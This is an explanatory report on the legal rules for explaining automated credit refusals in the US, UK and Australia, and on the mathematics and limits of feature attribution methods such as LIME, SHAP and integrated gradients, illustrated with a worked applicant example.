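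The CFPB's second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (September 2023), told lenders not to give vague reasons or tick the nearest box on the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms when the real reason was something else. If a model marked an applicant down for her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods he bought. This comes close to requiring lenders to identify the records they relied on, at least for this kind of data.

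The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that covered 67 guidance documents. It gave general reasons for the whole batch: guidance should reduce the burden on companies, the bureau was cutting back its enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It did not argue that either circular had misread the law, and it left open the possibility of keeping some of the documents after a review. The CFPB's web page *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023) now holds only a note that the second circular has been archived, but the bureau still displays the first in full, with no mention of the withdrawal.

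The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars never created duties of their own. ECOA still requires specific reasons, and the commentary still requires accurate ones. The example of the car's age still applies because it comes from the commentary. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which alters the rules on refusal notices. But one makes a notice less useful to some applicants by removing the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged one group more than others. An applicant who learns of such a practice from her notice can no longer use that test under Regulation B.

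Lenders are no longer subject to an official statement that complexity is no excuse, and they face much less federal pressure to act on that principle. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, and NCLC (2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. Lenders do not have to follow the reasoning in those documents, but a judge may find it persuasive.

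### Newer rules in the United States and abroad

Several newer laws apply beyond credit, to jobs, housing and health care. Most of them require less explanation of why a particular person was refused than Regulation B does.

| | Applies from | Trigger | What the affected person can learn | Individual decision or system in general? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2027 | A covered business makes a significant decision by automated means, without human involvement | How the system processed her information, what it produced and how the business used the output | Individual decision, on request |
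| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | A system's output materially influences a decision that goes against her | The system's role and, on request, the types, categories and sources of data | Role in the individual decision; data by type |
| United Kingdom | February 2026 | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | "Information" about the decision, with no list of contents | Individual decision |
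| Australia | 10 December 2026 | A program makes, or substantially and directly contributes to, decisions that could significantly affect people | The kinds of decisions and personal information involved, in a privacy policy | System in general |

Colorado's rules are weaker than those they replaced. The state's 2024 AI Act would have required a statement of the reasons for an adverse decision, but it never took effect. In August 2025, state senators considered a bill that would have let people ask for up to 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced a decision, but they passed only a delay. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could postpone the new law.

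The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires an organisation, within 30 days of an adverse decision, to describe in plain language the decision and the system's role in it. The description doesn't have to list the factors that counted most. The applicant can ask for human review where that is "commercially reasonable", and the reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output. The reviewer may therefore know why the system scored the applicant badly, while the applicant knows only that it used data from a credit bureau.

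Our applicant could use the Colorado law to ask for the phone bill to be corrected, since it is factually wrong, but the right to correction does not cover scores or predictions. If her lender has already sent her a federal notice that also meets Colorado's requirements, the lender does not have to send a second one. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

The attorney general must also adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what these disclosures contain, which could make the disclosures more specific. In October, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, responded to an interim draft by asking for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The draft kept the January date and offered only an assurance that enforcement would focus on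 "egregious and intentional violations".

California offers applicants a better explanation than Colorado does, but its rules cover fewer people. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. A Californian can ask how the system used her information, and what its parameters and output were. With some exceptions, the business must also let her opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. But the rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and they do not apply if a human reviewer understands the output, analyses it with the other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Colorado has no size threshold, and its rules can apply even when a person makes the final decision. A refused borrower may get little from California's rules, because the state's privacy act exempts much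 of the data governed by federal banking and credit reporting laws.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by fully automated means, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must give the affected person information about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she wants it. Unlike Article 22(3) of the EU's version, the binding text lists information among the safeguards, but it doesn't specify whether this means reasons, data or just the fact of automation. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when deciding this, but they don't have to follow it.

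These safeguards are of little use to someone who doesn't know that a system was involved. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people often don't know when a system was involved, and that the systems' opacity obscures the reasons for their results. One of its examples is software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee also found that no single body coordinates the many regulators involved, which leaves some people with no redress. In September 2026 it called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It also wants responsibility for preventing harm to rest with whoever is best able to prevent it, because developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

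Australia's new duty is the weakest of the four. An organisation covered by the Privacy Act must state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or help to make. It can write the policy before anyone applies and publish the same text for everyone. An Australian in our applicant's position would probably learn nothing new from reading that the lender uses credit histories to assess loans.

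## How do feature attribution methods divide a decision among its inputs?

When a machine-learning model scores applicants, the lender needs a feature attribution method to find the main reasons for a refusal. The best-known methods are LIME, Shapley values (usually in a version called SHAP) and integrated gradients. All three rely on how the model behaves on altered versions of the applicant's case, and all require choices that can change which input gets the largest share of the decision.

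### LIME

A complicated model may behave almost like a straight line if one looks only at cases very close to a single applicant's. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", relies on this. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by leaving out randomly chosen parts of it.
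2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a set number of inputs, and report its coefficients.

The linear model $g$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2, \quad \text{with} \quad \pi_x(z) = \exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the original case, $z$ an altered copy, $f$ the model's output and $D$ the distance between the two cases. The user sets the width $\sigma$, which determines how quickly the weights fall.

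The applicant with three records has only eight possible copies, including the original, so LIME can use them all. If each missing record halves a copy's weight, the coefficients are −20 for the missed payment (A), −20 for the stranger's phone bill (B) and −30 for the card near its limit (C). If the lender asked for a single item, LIME would return the card, which had no effect on the refusal. This is because the copies closest to her file lack just one record, and removing only A or only B changes nothing while the other remains. With equal weights, each coefficient would be −30. With a smaller $\sigma$, A and B would shrink towards zero and C would stay at −30.

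The coefficients also don't add up to her score. The fitted line predicts about 603 for her full file, but the model gave 610. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly nonlinear near the case. They suggest estimating how well the line fits and showing the user the result.

Software settings can change what a coefficient means. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that the LIME library by default sorts each continuous feature into quartiles and reports the effect of being in a given quartile. With that setting off, the coefficient for a continuous feature such as age is a slope.

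### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the output. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present. With $n$ inputs in a set $N$, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

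The term in square brackets is the change in output when $i$ joins the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore averages the change from adding $i$ over all orderings.

For the applicant, take the three records as players, and start from a clean file with 700 points:

| Order in which the records are added | A | B | C |
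|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −60 | 0 | −30 |
| A, C, B | −60 | 0 | −30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | −60 | −30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | −60 | −30 |
| C, A, B | −60 | 0 | −30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | −60 | −30 |
| **Average** | **−30** | **−30** | **−30** |

The shares sum to −90, the full change from 700 to 610. But they are equal, so a reader can't tell from them that A and B together decided the outcome while C was irrelevant.

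If the players are the two features instead of the three records, "any adverse mark" gets −60 and "card near its limit" gets −30. The three records had equal shares, but now the adverse-mark feature has twice the card's share, although the file and the model are the same. If the applicant had a third adverse mark, her score would still be 610, but each mark would get −20, and the card, still at −30, would have the largest share of any record. Adding more bad records of the same kind can therefore make each one look minor.

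Regrouping the values within a feature can have a similar effect. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found in experiments that merging racial categories in different ways shifted importance from race to other features.

The case for Shapley's formula is that it is the only one that meets four conditions, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) set out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The shares must sum to the total. Two interchangeable players must get the same share. A player that never changes anything must get zero. And a player's share in the sum of two games must equal the sum of its shares in each game.

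The proof breaks any game into simple ones in which a group of players earns something only when all its members are present. In the applicant's case, the deduction for adverse marks is −60 for A, −60 for B and 60 added back when both are present. A and B split the 60 equally, so each gets −60 + 30 = −30. Anyone who rejects the equal split has to give up one of the four conditions, most obviously the second. It requires A and B to get the same share because the scoring rule treats them alike, even though one of them is somebody else's debt.

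### SHAP and models built from trees

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP for models that need a value for every feature. SHAP sets $v(S)$ to the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, so the shares explain how the applicant's output differs from the average output.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of shares has all three of the following properties. *Local accuracy* requires the shares and the average to sum to the output. *Missingness* requires an absent input to get a share of zero. *Consistency* requires that if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever other inputs are present, that input's share does not fall. The theorem applies only once $v$ has been chosen, and it doesn't show how to choose it.

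"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" also showed that LIME's regression can produce Shapley values with a different choice of weights. In this version, called Kernel SHAP, the empty file and the full file get infinite weight, which forces the fitted line through both. With three records, the six combinations in between get equal weight, and the regression returns −30 for each record.

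Calculating the shares directly requires evaluating $v$ for every subset of the features, and twenty features have more than a million subsets. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents a fast method for calculating exact values for models made of decision trees, which are common in credit scoring.

To find $v(S)$ for one tree, a program starts at the top. If a branching point tests a feature in $S$, the program follows the applicant's answer. If the feature is not in $S$, the program goes down both branches and weights each by the proportion of training examples that took it. Repeating this for every subset and every tree takes time proportional to $TL2^M$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the maximum number of leaves in a tree and $M$ the number of features.

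The fast algorithm, Tree SHAP, handles all the subsets in one pass. As it goes down the tree, it tracks what proportion of the subsets would reach each branch. It keeps a separate count for each size of subset, because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size. At each leaf it reverses the steps for one feature at a time to work out how much that feature contributed. The running time is now proportional to $TLD^2$, where $D$ is the maximum depth. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features takes 0.08 seconds to explain.

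An example from the same paper shows why averaging over orders matters. A tree gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else, and the average risk is 20. An older method follows the tree from top to bottom and credits each change in expected risk to the feature tested at that step. For a patient with both symptoms, fever raises the expected risk from 20 to 40 and the cough raises it from 40 to 80, so fever gets 20 and the cough 40. A second model adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, and its tree tests for the cough first. Under the older method, the cough's share falls from 40 to 25, although the second model relies on it more. Under SHAP, its share rises from 30 to 35. In a survey for the paper, 34 people were asked to divide the 60-point rise in the first model, and an equal split was the most popular answer.

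Lundberg and colleagues partly address the tie between the applicant's records with *interaction values*, which separate an input's effect alone from its effect in combination with another. The applicant's values are −60 for A, −60 for B, −30 for C and +60 for the pair A and B. The positive value shows that A and B overlap, so removing only one of them gains her nothing. With many features, though, a table of these values is too long for most people to read.

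### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients for neural networks. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. The gradient at the applicant's own values can be misleading. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the entire output.

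The remedy is to start from a *baseline*, a comparison case $x'$, and add up the gradients along the straight line from it to the actual case $x$. For a model $F$, the share of input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

To see why the shares sum to the difference in output, let $h(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$ be the output at a point on the line. By the chain rule,

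$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $h(1) - h(0) = F(x) - F(x')$, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the shares. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, and they advise developers to check that it is close enough.

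The applicant's points table has no gradients, because a record is either on file or not. But one can write a smooth formula that agrees with the table on all eight combinations:

$$700 - 60(a + b - ab) - 30c,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1 if the record is present and 0 if it is absent. The gradient for $a$ is $-60(1-b)$, which averages −30 along the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Integrated gradients therefore gives each record −30, as Shapley values do. If we replace $a + b - ab$ with $1 - (1-a)(1-b)^2$, the formula still agrees with the table on every combination, but A now gets −20 and B gets −40. The difference comes entirely from how the two formulas treat fractions of a record, which no applicant has. This makes the method a better fit for pixels or sums of money than for records.

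Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even where both apply. For a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

### The choice of reference group

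Shapley values and integrated gradients divide up the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a baseline, which can be another person or an artificial input. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline because it contains no objects, but there is no obvious blank applicant. Setting every feature to zero doesn't solve the problem because, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out, the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. Zero months since the last missed payment, for example, is about the worst value that feature can have.

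The applicant can also be compared with a group. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that filling in missing features from the group's members gives the average of separate comparisons with each member. In the earlier example, the applicant's adverse mark gets −60 when compared with the 80% of all applicants who had no adverse mark, and 0 when compared with the other 20%. The average is −48, which equals the shortfall that the lender would calculate for its reason codes.

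In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2022) recommended a version of Shapley values that fills in missing features from a reference case. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) tested how much the choice of reference cases matters. They simulated credit files and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed. When they chose the 50 most similar to the applicant instead of a random 50, the leading reason changed for 32% of the refusals. Errors in the fitted model mattered much less. With the reference cases fixed, the model and the true risk formula agreed on the leading reason 93% of the time.

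One simulated applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her card limit. The random group was also using 53% on average, so her card use counted for almost nothing and her late payments were the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had paid late too, but they were using only 27% of their limits. When she was compared with them, her card use became the leading reason, with a share nearly twice that of her late payments. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. Both explanations are correct, but they compare her with different groups, and she can't tell which group the lender used from a letter that gives only the leading reason.

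*The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person who receives the explanation should choose the reference group. A refused applicant might well want to know how she differs from people like her who got the loan. Under Regulation B, the lender chooses the group.

### Filling in the missing features

The user must also decide how to fill in missing features. The *interventional* version draws their values from the whole reference group. The *conditional* version draws them only from people who match the applicant on the features that are present. The two versions agree if the features are independent of one another, but credit features rarely are.

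Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a small example that one can put in credit terms. A model outputs 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 if she has not. The file also contains a late fee, which the model ignores. Half of all applicants have both items and half have neither. For an applicant with both, the calculation is:

| Features present | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
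|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Missed payment | 1 | 1 |
| Late fee | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of missed payment** | **1/4** | **1/2** |
| **Share of late fee** | **1/4** | **0** |

In the conditional version, the late fee gets half the credit although the model never uses it. Anyone who knows about the fee can infer the missed payment, so learning of the fee raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1.

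Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, but they assumed that features were independent to make the calculation manageable, which gives the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that this simplification is correct because only the inputs that the model uses cause its output, however missed payments and fees are related in the outside world. In their view, researchers who try to approximate the conditional version more closely are making the explanations worse.

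Other researchers disagree. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. The conditional version can also reveal that one feature is standing in for another, which the interventional version hides. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which a lender's use of neighbourhood can stand in for race. A conditional method can give race a share of the decision even if the model never receives it as an input.

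Both versions have practical problems. The conditional version requires an estimate of how all the features relate to each other, and errors in that estimate affect the shares. The interventional version runs the model on combinations that may not exist, such as one person's card balance with another person's much lower limit. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this mismatch by treating balance, limit and the ratio between them as a single player.

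*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice should depend on the purpose. For a refusal notice, the interventional version is safer, because Regulation B does not let a lender cite a factor that its model ignored, such as the late fee. An auditor looking for hidden discrimination may have good reason to prefer the conditional version. Tree SHAP comes in both forms, and Sarpong and Commey note that they give different shares when features are correlated. A lender that reports only that it "used SHAP" has therefore left out an important detail, which version it used.

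### Explaining the score or the outcome

The shares so far divide the model's score, not the lender's decision. They would be the same if the lender had set its threshold at 600 and accepted the applicant, because the calculation doesn't use the threshold. The shares can, however, depend on the score's scale. Many models produce log odds, a transformed probability that can take any value. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that log odds of 0 and 4 average 2, but averaging the corresponding probabilities and converting the result back gives 1.05. Filling in missing features on one scale can therefore give different shares from doing so on the other.

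One can also explain the yes-or-no outcome directly by letting $v$ be 1 if the lender accepts and 0 if it refuses. With the threshold at 650, A and B get −1/2 each, and C, which made no difference, gets 0. With features as players, the adverse mark gets −1 and the card gets 0.

If the threshold were 620, the lender would refuse only applicants with both an adverse mark and a card near its limit. The two features would get −1/2 each. If the players were records instead, C would get −2/3 and A and B −1/6 each, so the adverse marks together would get −1/3 rather than −1/2. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that, in general, a group's Shapley value need not equal the sum of its members' values.

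Explaining the outcome removes the irrelevant card from the answer at 650, but the applicant still can't tell from the shares what to change. A and B each have a share of −1/2 at both 650 and 620. At 650, the shares are equal because either feature is enough for a refusal, so she has to get rid of both. At 620, they are equal because the lender refuses only when both are present, so she has to get rid of just one.

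## How far can a feature attribution be trusted?

One can calculate every share of the applicant's score exactly, but the shares still don't show her what to change. When a lender uses a more complex model, two standard methods may also give different reasons for the same refusal, and an outsider can't easily tell which reasons match the model. Most of the best-known evidence on this dates from 2018 to 2023. Results from 2025 and 2026 have mostly added to the doubts, though some researchers have also proposed stricter kinds of explanation.

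### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded if the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave one feature opposite signs, but not if only the numbers differed, since LIME's coefficients and Shapley values measure different things. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against.

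The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and three other gradient-based methods on four datasets. Their simplest measure is the overlap between the top $k$ features of two explanations:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}.$$

Here $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two sets of top features. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

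One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that one method's ranking tended to reverse the other's. Disagreement was generally stronger on a dataset of German loan applicants, which had twenty features. On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90, but for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, it was 0.001.

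In an online study, Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Two attribution methods can give different numbers without either being wrong, as LIME and Shapley values did for the applicant with three records. But lenders give "the main reasons" in a refusal letter without saying which quantity they calculated, so their choice of method can change the reasons without the applicant knowing there was a choice.

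*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more often. A lender would then get fewer contradictory explanations, but this would not show that the explanations are faithful, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Tests with randomised models

Breaking the model and checking whether the explanation changes can expose some unfaithful methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach to image classifiers, using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to the model. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. A map that stays the same after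 either change can't be describing what the original network learned.

Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed the test. Two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave nearly the same maps however many layers were random. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in its map after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the correlation with the original map's signed values had dropped to zero almost immediately. Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained model. People who judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible can therefore easily be fooled.

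Researchers have since questioned what passing or failing these tests proves. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model, and cites work in which the result depended on the task. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) points out that passing is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient. In the applicant's case, LIME would pass because scrambling the lender's points table would change its coefficients, yet on the real table it ranks the irrelevant card first.

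The same review describes a more demanding test, in which researchers create artificial data with a known rule, train a model on it and compare the explanations with the rule. A lender could do this with simulated credit files, but it would have to check that the model had learned the rule.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Suppose a different applicant uses 50% of her card limit, and the lender compares her with someone who uses 20%. Card use is the only difference between them. Here are three possible models, each of which follows a straight line between the values shown:

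| Card use | Score, model 1 | Score, model 2 | Score, model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (baseline) | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| 40% | 680 | 660 | 670 |
| 45% | 675 | 665 | 670 |
| 50% (applicant) | 670 | 670 | 670 |
| **Share of card use** | **−30** | **−30** | **−30** |
| **Effect of cutting use to 45%** | **+5** | **−5** | **0** |

Shapley values and integrated gradients both give card use a share of −30 under all three models, because the shares must add up to the difference in score. But cutting her card use slightly would help her under the first model, hurt her under the second and do nothing under the third.

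Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this result. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. The method is *complete* and *linear*. Completeness is the summing rule described earlier, under which the shares add up to the difference from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.
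2. The feature varies continuously around the person's value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range that the question is about. In the example, the question concerns values within five percentage points of 50%, and the baseline is at 20%.
3. The lender could have used any model from a rich enough class. Whatever the model does near the person's value, the class must include models that do the same there but follow other straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

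Now suppose that someone sees only the attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours the model shows near the person's value, such as rising or falling. Let *specificity* be the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that she identifies it correctly, and *sensitivity* the same for the second. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

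A coin toss, which ignores the attribution, does just as well because it also gives 0.5 for each. The proof shows that, for any local behaviour and any share, some model in the class has both. The class therefore contains a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution, whatever that attribution is.

This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that attributions usually mislead. Knowing more about the model can help. If the lender guarantees that higher card use never raises a score, the applicant can rule out model 2 but still can't tell model 1 from model 3. The theorem doesn't cover yes-or-no features, such as whether a missed payment is on file.

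Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested real networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time and recorded how the model responded. They then checked whether a user could have inferred from the attribution which direction to move the feature, or whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

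They recommend instead deciding on the question first and then running the model repeatedly. The applicant needs only one extra run to find out whether cutting her card use to 45% would help, but broader questions need many more. Checking whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features could take about 20,000 runs to detect a response more than 90% of the time, assuming that the output never changes too steeply. A lender can easily do that many, but an applicant with the limited "what-if" access that Freiesleben and colleagues proposed could not.

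### Irrelevant features with large shares

A separate line of research covers yes-or-no features. It calls a feature *relevant* to a result if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that result, and irrelevant otherwise. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
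|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1.5 |
| no | no | −0.5 |

For a person with a yes for both features, feature 1 guarantees an output of 1 and feature 2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75. If we learn feature 1 first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1. If we learn it second, the expected output falls from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so feature 1 gets a share of 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if we learn it first and nothing if we learn it second, so it gets a share of 0.25, which is the whole difference between this person's output and the average.

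If the model is a decision tree that tests feature 1 first, it never reads feature 2 in this case. A lender that chose its reasons by these shares would cite a factor the model hadn't used, which Regulation B forbids. The shares are already exact, so calculating them more precisely wouldn't help. In a larger tree from the same paper, the only feature that determines the decision again gets 0, and an irrelevant feature gets −0.5.

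Shapley shares can mislead because they average over other people's cases. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) explains that someone can change the shares at will by altering the model's output in regions that have no bearing on the prediction. A feature the model never uses still gets zero, as Shapley's conditions require, but a feature that matters for some people and not for the person who asked can get a misleading share.

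Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had a larger Shapley value, ignoring sign, than a relevant one for at least one input. The problem was less common when counted by input, occurring in 105,184 of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, or about 10%. An irrelevant feature had the largest value in 1.90% of the functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that the problem can arise with any number of features. These results don't show how often it happens in lending, because the models banks use aren't a random sample of all possible functions.

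A defender of SHAP could reply that the values serve a different purpose, which is to explain how a person's output came to differ from the average. For that purpose, giving feature 2 a positive share is reasonable, because people with a yes on feature 2 have higher outputs on average. The reply is mathematically sound, but it doesn't help a lender that has to state why it refused a particular person.

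### When the explainer may face a challenge

The errors described so far are unintentional. But the applicant may complain about or sue the lender, which writes the explanation and usually chooses the method, the baseline and the wording.

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that someone can build a model that discriminates in its real decisions but looks harmless when LIME or SHAP explains it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey this finding and related work on "fairwashing", in which an organisation presents a fair-looking substitute model to an auditor who relies on explanations. They conclude that explanations added after the fact can't certify that a model reasons fairly. They argue that better algorithms won't remove this limit, because judging a model's reasoning from its observed behaviour requires assumptions about cause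 and effect.

Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that such explanations fail whenever the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. There is often no agreed correct explanation to compare with, so the explainer can, without lying, choose whichever of many defensible explanations suits it. The earlier examples support this argument, since changing the reference group or benchmark can change the main reason given for the same refusal.

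Our applicant's lender has this kind of choice between citing the adverse marks and citing the card. If it cites the marks, she may check her file, find the stranger's phone bill and dispute it, whereas if it cites the card, she will probably just pay down her balance. The lender shouldn't cite the card, but it could defend doing so by pointing to LIME's largest coefficient.

Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. A lender could publish a *commitment* to its model, a short code that fixes the model without revealing it. With each refusal, it would send a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets anyone check that a calculation used the committed model without seeing the model. In 2025, Yadav and colleagues developed proofs of this kind for versions of LIME. A proof would prevent the lender from explaining one model while using another. It would also show that the lender followed the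 stated procedure, but not that the procedure was good, so LIME's answer about the card would pass.

### Stricter explanations

Tree SHAP computes exact values, so it avoids the sampling error in Kernel SHAP. An auditor who reruns it with the same model, data and settings should get the same shares. But Létoffé and colleagues' counterexamples also use exact values for trees, so exactness doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant features.

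A lender could also fix one baseline in advance and disclose it, so that it can't pick a convenient comparison for each applicant, but the attributions would still depend on which baseline it chose. In the two-feature example, a baseline with "no" for both features gives feature 1 a share of 0.5 and feature 2 a share of 1, while a baseline with "no" for feature 1 and "yes" for feature 2 gives shares of −0.5 and 0. Only the second result reflects that feature 2 made no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the baseline affected how well integrated gradients performed, and that users can't tell in advance which baseline is right without knowing a lot about the data and the model.

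Logic-based explanations give a guarantee instead of an average. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set of inputs that guarantees the result whatever the other inputs are. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set of inputs that could reverse the result if changed, like the sets that Fernández-Loría and colleagues defined. For the applicant with three records, the missed payment (A) and the phone bill (B) are each an abductive explanation, because either one guarantees a refusal. The only contrastive explanation is A and B together. She would learn from the full set of explanations that either record was enough for a refusal and that both would have to be removed for her to be approved.

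Létoffé and colleagues also use this idea to correct Shapley values. They set $v(S)$ to 1 if the inputs in $S$ guarantee the result and 0 if they don't, then apply the usual formula. For the refused applicant, this gives A and B equal shares and the card nothing, which is the same split as dividing the yes-or-no outcome gave.

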